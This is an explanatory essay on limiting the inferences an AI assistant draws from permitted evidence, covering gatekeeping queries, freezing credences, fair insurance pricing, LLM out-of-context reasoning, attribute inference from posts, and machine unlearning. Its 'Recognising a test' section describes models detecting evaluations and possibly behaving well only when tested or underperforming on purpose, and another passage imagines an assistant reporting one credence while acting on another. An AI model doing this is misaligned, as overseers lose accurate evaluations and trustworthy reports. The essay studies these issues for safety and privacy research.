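An auditor can also let refusals reveal some information. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes working out what each refusal reveals and taking it into account when judging later questions. The gatekeeper could adapt this idea by always refusing when the trips took place and refusing at random in a few fortnights when they didn't. Refusing in one out of 900 fortnights without the trips lowers the ratio of a refusal to just below 19, and refusing in 17% of them lowers it to 2.7, an ε of 1. Adding false trips to 17% of these diaries had the same effect, but refusing doesn't put anything false in the diary.

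### Gatekeepers that model the reader

Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, turned the simulatable rule into a working system. Their software keeps a probability distribution for the questioner's beliefs about the secret. Before answering a question, it calculates what the questioner would believe after each possible answer. If any possible answer would raise the questioner's confidence about the secret above a chosen threshold, the software refuses and leaves the distribution unchanged. Otherwise it gives the true answer and updates the distribution.

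Calculating these beliefs exactly can take too long, so the software approximates them in a way that may overstate what the questioner knows but never understates it. Some refusals will therefore be unnecessary, but the approximation doesn't cause any leaks.

Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin built a similar gatekeeper, Angerona, for databases whose entries are correlated (*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference*, 2017). In their deliberately simple example, every patient has a 5% chance of lung cancer, plus 15 percentage points for each parent who has it and 25 points for smoking. A researcher, Mallory, must not reach a credence of 50% that any given patient has cancer. One patient, Carl, and his father, Bob, both smoke, but his mother, Alice, doesn't. Mallory begins with a credence of 35% that Carl has cancer. Learning that Alice has it would raise this to 49.5%, and then learning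 that Bob has it too would raise it to 60%.

Angerona refuses both questions in the original example because it also protects the parents' diagnoses. If Carl's diagnosis were the only secret, it would answer the question about Alice and refuse the one about Bob, whatever Bob's diagnosis. The news about Alice multiplies the odds that Carl has cancer by 1.8, while the news about Bob multiplies them by only 1.5. Angerona's ceiling, like the one the managers considered earlier, would therefore allow the stronger clue and block the weaker one. Angerona also doesn't protect any secret that a user already believes more strongly than the ceiling allows, such as that Alice doesn't have cancer, which Mallory thinks is 95% likely from the start.

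The managers could fix this by changing only the final test, so that the gatekeeper checks each possible answer against their limit on the total change in the odds instead of against a ceiling.

Guarnieri and colleagues tested Angerona on a PC with invented databases of 1,000 to 100,000 patients and 100 secrets. After a one-time preparation stage of under two and a half minutes, checking a question took less than 300 milliseconds. This is fast enough for an office diary, but speed is guaranteed only when the questions are simple, such as whether Alice has cancer, and the network of correlations has no loops. Even two children of the same couple create a loop, because each child is linked to both parents. A diary also contains a loop if a sale affects both flights and hotel bookings, and flights affect hotel bookings too. Angerona can still protect secrets in such cases, but the calculations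 may take far too long.

The gatekeeper also needs an accurate record of what each user believes at the start, and Guarnieri and colleagues say that determining those beliefs precisely is still an open problem. If the assistant has a cousin at an investment bank, a gatekeeper with no record of the cousin will miscalculate. Calderón Trilla and colleagues reply that their software needs only a range of beliefs that includes the questioner's real ones. The range helps when the starting beliefs are uncertain, but the guarantee still assumes that the questioner learns nothing about the secret from any other source.

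### Blurring an entry

The managers could use randomised response instead of refusing, as survey researchers do for embarrassing questions. They blur the entry that shows whether the director made the three trips by tossing a coin in private. If it lands heads, they show the true entry. If it lands tails, they toss again and show "trips" for heads and "no trips" for tails. The entry is then right 75% of the time, and "trips" is three times as likely to appear if the director made the trips as it is if the director did not. The entry's own ε is therefore the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

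The effect on the forbidden fact is smaller, because the trips are only a clue to it:

P("trips" shown | sale) = 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 45%

P("trips" shown | no sale) = 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26%

The likelihood ratio is 1.73, so ε for the sale is 0.55. The assistant who starts at 1% rises to 1.7% instead of 17%, and the newspaper reader who starts at 30% rises to 43% instead of 90%.

If the managers want an ε of 1 for the sale and trust their figures of 40% and 2%, they can show the wrong entry 14% of the time. If they don't trust those figures, they can give the entry itself an ε of 1, which requires the 27% error rate mentioned earlier. The extra errors protect any fact that affects the entry only through the trips, however closely the two are linked. Either way, the managers should toss the coins once and keep the result, so that the assistant can't average out the errors by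 looking repeatedly.

Even an error rate of 14% would ruin the diary. Directors rarely make three such trips in a fortnight, so false entries would outnumber true ones. With a 1% chance of a sale, about seven in eight of the trips the assistant saw in the diary would be false.

### Taking in the clue but freezing the credence

The managers' remaining option is to show the assistant the true diary, but tell it to keep its credence in a sale at 1% and learn whatever else it can. The assistant could do this with a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for experiences that change a credence without making anything certain. If q is the new credence in F, the probability of any other event A becomes

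P(A | F, E) × q + P(A | not F, E) × (1 − q)

The assistant updates on the evidence E twice, once assuming a sale and once assuming no sale. It then averages the two results, weighting them by its prior probability for q instead of the posterior that an ordinary reasoner would use.

Suppose the assistant has seen a clue with a likelihood ratio of 20 and wants to forecast whether the director will go abroad next month. The probability is 90% if there is a sale and 30% if there isn't, and the clue doesn't otherwise affect it. An ordinary assistant uses a credence of 16.8%:

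0.168 × 90% + 0.832 × 30% = 40%

The assistant with the frozen credence uses 1%:

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 30% = 31%

That is the same forecast it would have made without the clue. The clue is more useful for other questions. A director who has just visited the competitor's city three times may well go again, whatever the reason. Suppose the probability of a fourth trip is 80% if there is a sale and 50% if there isn't. The ordinary forecast is then 55% and the frozen one is 50%, while an assistant that didn't know about the earlier trips might say 5%. So an assistant with a frozen credence can still use most of the information that a gatekeeper would have withheld.

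### The same formula in insurance

Actuaries use this calculation when the law forbids them to charge men and women different prices. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) restates a price that Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich defined in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. The insurer first estimates the expected claims for every combination of sex and permitted information, such as the type of car. It then averages the estimates for men and women, with the same weights for every customer. The most natural weights are the shares of men and women among all customers, which corresponds to freezing the credence at the prior.

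Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of sports cars and hatchbacks. Men own 80% of the sports cars and 20% of the hatchbacks. With invented claims, the prices are:

| | Expected claims, men | Expected claims, women | Price if the insurer ignores sex | Price with the share of men fixed at 50% | Price with the share fixed at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | £700 | £400 | £640 | £550 | £595 |
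| Hatchback | £300 | £200 | £220 | £250 | £265 |
| Average price | | | £430 | £400 | £430 |

An insurer that only deletes the column for sex will charge £640 to insure a sports car, partly because most sports car owners are men, and a woman who owns one will pay the same price. Actuaries call this proxy discrimination. Fixing the share of men at 50% removes the inference from car to sex, but the insurer still charges more for the car itself.

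*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes the same kind of correction for statistical models in general. An analyst includes the forbidden trait when fitting the model, so that the other variables don't absorb its effect, and then makes every prediction with the trait set to its average value. Pope and Sydnor say this can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that banning the correlated variables would lose. One of the proposals for regulating AI that Prince and Schwarcz make in the *Iowa Law Review* would similarly require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the variables they are allowed to use.

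The 50% price brings in £30 less per customer than the insurer expects to pay out. If the insurer instead fixes the share of men at 65%, the prices cover the claims. *A multi-task network approach* allows for such choices. But 65% isn't the insurer's estimate of anything. Similarly, an assistant might have to hold a false credence to make its forecasts right on average.

The method also relies on assumptions about causes, because its formula has a causal justification only if claims arise in a certain way. If being a man leads someone to buy a sports car, it is less clear what to remove. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), later researchers have separated the effects of a protected trait by causal pathway, but someone still has to decide which pathways are unfair. Others may object that the prices aren't equal enough. In the example,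 men still pay £490 on average and women £310, because men own more of the expensive cars.

Finally, the insurer needs data on customers' sex to calculate a price that doesn't depend on it. Prince and Schwarcz's proposals include making firms collect and disclose such data. That may be acceptable in insurance, where the law mainly governs how insurers use the information. The managers, however, wanted the assistant not to have the information at all.

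### Is a frozen credence ignorance?

The assistant with the frozen credence still remembers the clue and knows that the clue is 20 times as likely if there is a sale as if there isn't. If the managers lifted their rule, the assistant could multiply its odds by 20 and reach 17% without looking at the diary again. Someone whom a gatekeeper had kept from seeing the clue couldn't do that.

Meanwhile, the assistant's beliefs don't match its evidence. It would accept slightly more than £1 for a ticket that pays £100 if there is a sale, although its evidence makes the ticket worth £17. Its other forecasts will be wrong too. In the earlier example, 238 of 10,000 companies show the three trips, and about 95 of their directors will go abroad next month, but the frozen forecast predicts 73. An assistant that handled many such companies would notice that these directors travel more than it expected,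 and the errors would be evidence about how often such trips go with a sale.

The assistant also has to apply the frozen credence everywhere. If it lets slip an ordinary forecast of 40% for the trip abroad, anyone who knows the figures of 90% and 30% can work backwards:

(40% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 17%

Even a forecast that follows the rule can reveal the clue to someone else. If the assistant tells a colleague that the director has a 50% chance of going back to the competitor's city, the colleague, who hasn't promised to freeze any beliefs, may guess that the director has already been there several times.

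The managers could use the assistant's forecast of the trip abroad to test whether it has frozen its credence. A forecast of 40% would clearly show that it hasn't, but an assistant that gives 31% might have calculated both numbers and plan to act on the 40%.

Freezing has one advantage over withholding. If the company announces a sale, the assistant can set q to 100%, and its beliefs about everything else will already take the diary into account. A frozen credence might be enough for managers who only want to prevent the assistant from acting on a suspicion. But freezing seems closer to promising not to use a fact than to not learning it. The diary also still breaks the update limit as defined earlier, because that limit applies to the likelihood ratio of what the assistant sees, which freezing its credence doesn't change.

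### Who does the accounting?

Suppose the managers tell the assistant to read the diary but not let it change the estimated odds of a sale by more than a factor of 2.7. To obey, the assistant has to calculate how much the diary would change them without the limit. It finds a factor of 20, and now knows what an unrestricted reader would conclude. It can report a smaller change, but it has already made the inference the rule was supposed to prevent. Freezing the credence has the same problem, because the assistant has to notice the connection between the trips and a sale to know what to correct for.

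One solution is to give the calculation to someone else. If the managers do it, it reveals nothing new to them, since they already know whether there is a sale. An outside checker could also do it without learning the secret by following the simulatable rule, which uses only the table of probabilities and a record of what the assistant has seen. The checker then learns no more about the sale from the diary than the assistant does. A checker who blurs entries, or who refuses at random to disguise other refusals, has to read the true entries and may learn a great deal.

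The assistant may still get the result of the checker's calculation if the two share a memory or if the assistant can ask why the checker refused. Giving each assistant a separate checker brings back the problem of the two vetters. Angerona tracks each user's beliefs individually, so Mallory and a friend could probably learn more together than either is allowed to.

The alternative is to calculate the limits before any evidence arrives. This avoids the basic difficulty, because the table gives only the probability of each entry with and without a sale, not which entries are in the diary. Watson's publishers, for example, could have chosen which two million letters to remove by studying which positions vary together in other people's DNA, without needing to know which version of APOE he had.

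An assistant could even use limits calculated in advance to police itself. It would keep the running total described earlier and skip any entry that could push the total past the limit. The total would never exceed the limit, so knowing the total would do no harm. The drawback is the same as with a simulatable gatekeeper: with an ε of 1, the assistant could never read the entry about the trips, even in the great majority of fortnights, when there were no trips.

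But the assistant learns what to look for by calculating the table. This makes stray evidence more informative, even though the assistant's credence in a sale hasn't changed. Before the calculation, it may never have connected the competitor's city with a sale. Afterwards, if it overhears in the lift that the finance director has been there three times, it will know that the remark has a likelihood ratio of 20.

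The managers would therefore do better to keep the table to themselves and give the assistant only a list of entries it may read. Even then, a list that allows every trip except those to one city suggests which company might be the buyer. They could avoid this by leaving out all the director's travel, but then someone else would have to book it.

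## Do language models infer facts they were never given?

The assistant in the diary examples has usually been an ideal reasoner that knows the likelihood ratio of every entry and applies Bayes' rule without mistakes. Language models aren't ideal reasoners. They can miss a conclusion that their data practically prove, or reach one without mentioning it. Determining whether a model has learned a forbidden fact therefore requires distinguishing between what the data contain, what the model could extract from them, and what it has extracted.

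### Information that only some reasoners can use

Suppose the managers encrypt the diary with RSA, a cipher that lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key decrypt it. With the basic form of RSA, an assistant with unlimited time could encrypt every possible diary with the published key until one result matched the encrypted diary. For that assistant, the encrypted diary has the same likelihood ratios as the plain one, so the finance director's three trips still multiply the odds of a sale by 20. An assistant with an ordinary computer can't read the diary, so its estimate of the probability of a sale stays at 1%.

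Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this difference. They describe a reasoner by the set V of prediction methods it can use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its surprise is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the true one. The usable information that E provides about F is

I_V(E → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | E)

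where H_V(F) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve without E, and H_V(F | E) is the lowest it can achieve with E. If V contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's mutual information.

In the simple case of the penny and the pound, each statement was harmless alone, but the two together were decisive. An assistant that can only add up the evidence from each statement separately learns nothing, while one that can also compare the statements learns one bit of information.

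Computing can therefore create usable information. Decoding or summarising a diary can't increase what an ideal reasoner learns from it on average, but it can increase what a real one learns. Usable information can also grow because the reasoner improves. Adding methods to V never reduces the usable information about a yes-or-no fact, as long as every reasoner can at least state the base rate. A diary that is safe with this year's assistant may therefore be unsafe with next year's, even if its entries stay the same.

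A reasoner that could extract a fact may not have done so. For example, an assistant may have the private key to an encrypted diary but never have decrypted it.

### Finding a city from its distances

Developers who delete a dangerous fact from a model's training data may leave clues to it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such clues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on examples that gave distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337".

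One distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around the known city, and three distances usually leave only one possible location. The researchers made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away and adding errors of up to 200 km to the distances. City 50337 was Paris, and the other four were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had about 5,000 examples, none of which named any of the five cities.

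When the researchers asked ten fine-tuned models which city each place was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned only that the answer was one of the five cities would have been right 20% of the time. Going from 20% to 56% multiplies the odds by about 5. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked which of five foods was common in the hidden city, with the other four coming from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

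GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning. So the fine-tuned models probably combined the clues during training rather than while answering.

The models often failed when the answer was obscure. If the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong preference for famous cities, acquired in its original training. In Bayesian terms, Istanbul had a much higher prior. An ideal reasoner would have overcome that prior, because thousands of distances are easily enough to distinguish two cities about 350 km apart. The researchers chose five famous cities to avoid this problem, so the 56% figure is probably too high for an ordinary town.

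In another of their experiments, models failed to use strong evidence about how biased a coin was. Each document reported one toss, and each coin had 1,500 tosses. Some models trained on coins that landed on their favoured side 80% of the time, and others on coins that did so 70% of the time. If 1,200 of 1,500 tosses land on one side, the likelihood ratio in favour of 80% over 70% is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Yet when the researchers asked which figure was right, every model preferred 80%, including those trained on the 70% coins.

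The models' final answers gave no evidence that they had learned the difference between the coins, but models trained on the 80% coins gave "80%" a higher probability than the others did. Using these probabilities, the researchers correctly sorted 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by the coins they were trained on.

A third task resembled the three-coin puzzle, in which no pair of statements revealed anything about the penny. The documents showed only whether the sum of several hidden bits was odd or even. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for an ideal reasoner.

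Treutlein and colleagues measured the probabilities the models gave to answers as well as the answers themselves, so their results come close to measuring a shift in credence. The factors of 5 and 4 are rough, because they use averages and assume the models started by guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given. The researchers still thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complicated inferences that matter for safety.

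Later researchers have found models drawing conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained only to make risky choices and then reported "I am risky". According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it came from the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also infer which sources are reliable. If their training examples agree with one source and contradict another, they absorb more of the first source's other claims. These are different tasks, so the results don't show how often a current model would find Ankara, but they do suggest that a developer can't list everything that a set of training examples will teach.

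### Guessing who wrote a post

Models can infer much more from text in their prompt. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including each writer's age, sex, income and location. In an example they wrote to illustrate the method, someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

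GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. But Staab and colleagues had worked out the "right" answers by reading the profiles themselves. They included only the 1,066 answers they were confident about, roughly a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight attributes and 520 people. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with people about attributes that people could infer, not how often it would be right about a writer chosen at random.

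They then used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the attributes that people had found easiest, but by only 8 on the hardest. The tool removed explicit mentions of these details but left many of the clues, such as regional slang.

We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these results, because accuracy depends on how common each answer was. If 90% of the writers were men, a model could score 90% on sex by always answering "man". But Staab and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Twitter users, with equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 read 100 tweets by each user and correctly identified the sex of 1,715 of the 1,900. If it was equally accurate for both sexes, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1,715/185, or about 9.

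The best specialised program in a 2018 competition was right 82.2% of the time on the same kind of data, or about 4.6 right answers for every wrong one. Usable information about the users' sex rose from at least 0.32 bits to at least 0.54, out of a possible 1. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different samples, but the improvement came from the language model rather than from the tweets.

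These figures describe what someone learns from GPT-4's answer. Staab and colleagues didn't measure GPT-4's own credence. Asking for three guesses in order shows how the model ranks the answers, but not how much credence it gives each one.

According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit data because the profiles were sensitive. Many later researchers instead use SynthPAI, a public collection of comments that language models wrote as invented people. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) repeated Staab and colleagues' method with GPT-4o and got 88.7% on SynthPAI. They also tried it on real Reddit histories whose authors had given their own age and sex in a label beside their username, so the correct answers didn't depend on researchers' guesses. After they removed comments that directly disclosed either attribute, GPT-4o was still right 92.1% of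 the time.

Khan and colleagues built a system that cites the posts behind each guess about a user, to find out which posts were revealing. It cited about 3% of a typical Reddit user's posts. A model that saw only those posts was right 52% of the time, compared with 85% for their system with the whole history. A few posts therefore contain much of the evidence, but the others add a lot.

In the same test, a model that saw an equal number of random posts was right only 7.5% of the time. That is much worse than guessing, since guessing everyone's sex would give about 25% even if every answer about age were wrong. The model must usually have declined to guess, and the scoring counted this as failure. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports that rewriting people's posts can reduce the accuracy of openly available models to below 5%. That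 is also worse than guessing for an attribute like sex, so the rewriting probably lowers accuracy more by making models decline to answer than by removing clues.

Newer models still have difficulty inferring some attributes. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking described people from their conversations with it. Its descriptions of their lifestyle and behaviour received high scores 83% of the time, compared with 45% for its descriptions of their families. But a model doesn't need every attribute to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) removed links and usernames from online profiles but kept employers, interests and the names of acquaintances, which its authors considered too broad to identify anyone alone. It reports that models with web search could still trace such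 profiles to real people.

### Recognising a test

Here the forbidden fact is whether the conversation is a test, and the permitted evidence is the conversation itself. Testers want to find out how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability. It may also behave worse than usual because it infers that its actions will have no real consequences. Ideally, the conversation would therefore be as likely to occur in ordinary use as in a test, which means a likelihood ratio of 1.

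In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) credit Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. Needham's team showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of a model using tools to carry out a task.

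Li and colleagues gave newer models 746 transcripts, 413 of which were tests. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Across 12 models, AUROC for identifying the tests ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

AUROC doesn't determine a likelihood ratio by itself. We can estimate one by assuming that the scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of the same width, and that the model calls a transcript a test if its score is past the midpoint between the two averages:

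| Result | AUROC | Likelihood ratio of the answer "test" | Credence after starting at 1% | Credence after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 2.2 | 2.2% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 4.2 | 4.1% | 81% |
| Needham's best result with tools | 0.95 | 7.2 | 6.8% | 88% |

A model in public use has far more real conversations than tests, so it would be wrong to conclude from a typical transcript that the model was probably being tested. But the table's figures are averages, so an exam question with four lettered options is probably much stronger evidence of a test than the table suggests, and a test that copies a real office task may be much weaker evidence.

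Some of the cues have little to do with testing. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least like tests. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, mainly because of that model's style. OpenAI researchers have suggested making tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and generating a new one. If the testers pick the conversations at random, the users' messages are equally likely in a test and in real use, so their likelihood ratio is 1. But the earlier replies may come from another model, and Li and colleagues found that the other model's style still affected the scores after they regenerated up to nine messages.

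The models also relied on different cues depending on the question. On two sets of realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but it answered "test" at least 89% of the time when asked where the conversation came from, on the same transcripts. It seems to have treated the tasks, fairly accurately, as real work that somebody had put into a test.

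Li and colleagues' score, "P(eval)", is the share of questions to which the model answers "test". It isn't a credence, because a model that was 60% sure each time could score 100%. The question itself may also suggest the idea of a test to the model. AUROC corrects for this if the question raises every score equally, but not if it affects the scores of ambiguous transcripts more. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

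### What an answer shows about a credence

To measure an update, a researcher needs the model's credence with and without the evidence. This is easier with a model than with a human assistant, because the researcher can run one copy with the diary and another without it. If the estimated probability of a sale is 1% without the diary and 17% with it, the diary has multiplied the odds by about 20.

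*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases like this one, defined as the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence changes the probability of the true answer. If there is a sale, the diary raises that probability from 1% to 17% and provides 4.1 bits. If there isn't, the diary lowers it from 99% to 83% and provides −0.25 bits. The model would then have made a better prediction by ignoring the diary, even though it reasoned correctly.

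The researcher still has to decide which number to treat as the model's credence. A model calculates a probability for each word it might write next, so one candidate is the probability it gives to "yes". Another is the percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. A third is the probability implied by its choices, such as how much it bets.

Different measures of what a model has learned can disagree. When the coins in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment landed on one side 80% of the time, the fine-tuned models gave that side a probability of about 97%. For the 70% coins, they gave about 82%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's earlier training of the models on human feedback had pushed their probabilities towards the extremes. The odds at 97% are about eight times the odds at 80%, so someone who treated the models' word probabilities as credences could badly overstate an update. GPT-4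 was also poor at saying whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, but it usually bet on the right side.

A percentage the model writes is only more text, and the model's other answers may not fit it. A researcher can compare the percentage with the model's forecasts and plans, as the managers could with the assistant's frozen credence. If they conflict, the plans are probably the better guide, but a match is only weak evidence of honesty.

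A model's silence is even less informative about what it has inferred. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 responses from each of six models to a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Li and colleagues treat the share of responses that do show such signs as a lower bound on recognition. They cite earlier work by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In that work, models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of it.

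Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) took a small sample of the numbers that a Qwen model stores while processing text, and used them to estimate the ages of SynthPAI's 300 invented authors. The estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing a typical age. The program that made the estimates never had access to the authors' comments, and the model hadn't generated any text about their ages.

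This doesn't prove that the model had worked out the authors' ages. Its stored numbers summarise the text, so they might contain only the clues, and a second program might be doing the inference. If that program finds nothing, the model may still have worked out the ages. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network can store a fact in a form so complicated that a simple program can hardly use it.

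Changing the stored numbers is a better test of whether the model uses them. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that correlated with recognising tests. Strengthening or removing the pattern changed the model's behaviour on safety tests, which suggests that the model was probably using that information, whether or not it mentioned a test.

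## Does deleting a fact from a language model remove what implies it?

Developers sometimes discover after training that a model has learned something it shouldn't have, such as a person's private details. European law gives people a right to have such data erased, and researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on the data. Retraining a large model without the data is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which alter a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data or facts. But a model that can identify Paris from its distances to other cities might also reconstruct a deleted fact from related facts that remain.

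### The retrained model as the standard

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave an early mathematical definition of successful deletion. Let D be the training data, x the record to delete, A the training procedure and M the procedure that removes x from the finished model. Training involves some randomness, so A and M each produce a range of possible models. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for all D and x and for any set T of possible models,

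e^−ε ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

Someone who examines the model can then hardly tell whether the developer deleted the record or never had it. Retraining from scratch without the record gives an ε of zero. Differentially private training also qualifies, without a deletion step, because the model hardly depends on any one record.

A model altered to remove a training example can still contain proof that it was trained on that example, even if its parameters are close to those of a model retrained without it. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model with a separate weight for each training example. The weight is exactly zero if the model was never trained on that example, so any nonzero weight, however small, proves that it was. Their method hides such traces by adding noise during training, but they developed it for linear models, which are far simpler than language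 models.

Retraining is still the usual standard for judging whether a model has forgotten something. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the range of models that retraining could produce as its ideal reference. It reports that a model whose answers suggest forgetting can still differ from retrained models in its internal activity.

### What a perfect deletion leaves behind

Suppose a model's training data include a press release announcing the company's sale, along with many documents about the finance director's travel. The travel documents have a combined likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of a sale. The developer deletes the press release and retrains the model, which achieves certified removal with an ε of zero. But an ideal reasoner could still use the remaining documents to raise the probability of a sale from 1% to 17%. This multiplies the odds by 20, which exceeds the managers' limit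 of 19.

We can work out how certified removal relates to an update limit. Let K be the largest factor by which the remaining data could multiply or divide the odds of F. Someone who examines the altered model can then change their log odds by at most

2ε + ln K

The first term comes from the deleted record. The altered model's probabilities can differ from a retrained model's by a factor of e^ε if F is true, and by another factor of e^ε in the opposite direction if F is false. The second term comes from the retrained model, which depends on F only through the remaining data. Better unlearning methods can reduce only the first term, so in the example the second is still 3.0 even if the first is zero.

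If nothing else in the data is correlated with F, K is 1 and certified removal does provide an update limit of 2ε. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that the retraining standard implicitly relies on a similar assumption, that the deleted records share little information with the rest. They propose comparing the altered model with one trained only on the records the system relies on. Those records can't reveal more about the deleted ones than the full remaining data would, but they may reveal just as much.

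In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that retraining a model removes only information that someone can find and delete from its training data. A model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. They therefore distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs, and argue that neither guarantees the other.

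### Deleting facts by strict rules

If related facts can restore a deleted one, an obvious remedy is to delete some of them too. Wu, Yadav and colleagues call this deep unlearning in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). They start with a list of everything the model knows and a set of logical rules. A fact is deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it by applying the rules to the facts that remain.

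In one example, the fact to be deleted is that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and under the rules used in the example, those two facts imply the target. Deleting either of them would block this deduction. But the same fact can usually be deduced in other ways, for instance from facts about brothers and sisters, so deeply unlearning one fact can mean deleting more than ten others.

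Wu and colleagues trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to make the models unlearn 55 facts, one at a time, using four methods. For each target fact, they measured how much each method deleted of a smallest set of facts whose removal would prevent the target from being deduced, and how many of the other facts the model kept. No method averaged 80% on both measures. The best result on Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) was deleting 75% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the others. The target may still be deducible from the necessary facts that remain.

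This test covers only strict rules, which correspond to infinite likelihood ratios, so it doesn't detect weaker evidence. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples of success, the only related fact left is that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. No rule leads from that fact to the target, but Wyatt's surname is also Ross. The researchers gave invented children their father's surname, usually gave them a parent's birthplace, and chose their birth years to fit their mother's. A reader who knew this could use the biographical facts as evidence about who someone's parents were. The test counts those facts as unrelated knowledge, so a method scores better for keeping them.

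### Adding up what the model still believes

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) replaced the rules with a judge that can weigh uncertain evidence. They took their facts from YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million statements, mostly drawn from Wikipedia, that each link one person, place or organisation to another. They chose 200 facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned, and 200 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had.

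They tried five unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the target fact less probable.
- Random labels trains the model on wrong answers.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the target's probability relative to the original model.
- NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the target with ordinary training on facts to keep.
- SCRUB trains the model to differ from its old self on the target and to imitate it elsewhere.

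After unlearning, the researchers searched for related facts that the model still believed. They asked the model about the target subject's links to other things in YAGO3-10, then about the links from those things, up to three steps away. The model answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each question. The researchers corrected the answer probabilities for overconfidence, calculated their entropy, and kept a fact if the model chose "yes" and the entropy was at most one bit. They then gave these facts and their confidence levels to OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts implied the target. A method's effectiveness is the average proportion by which it lowered this score.

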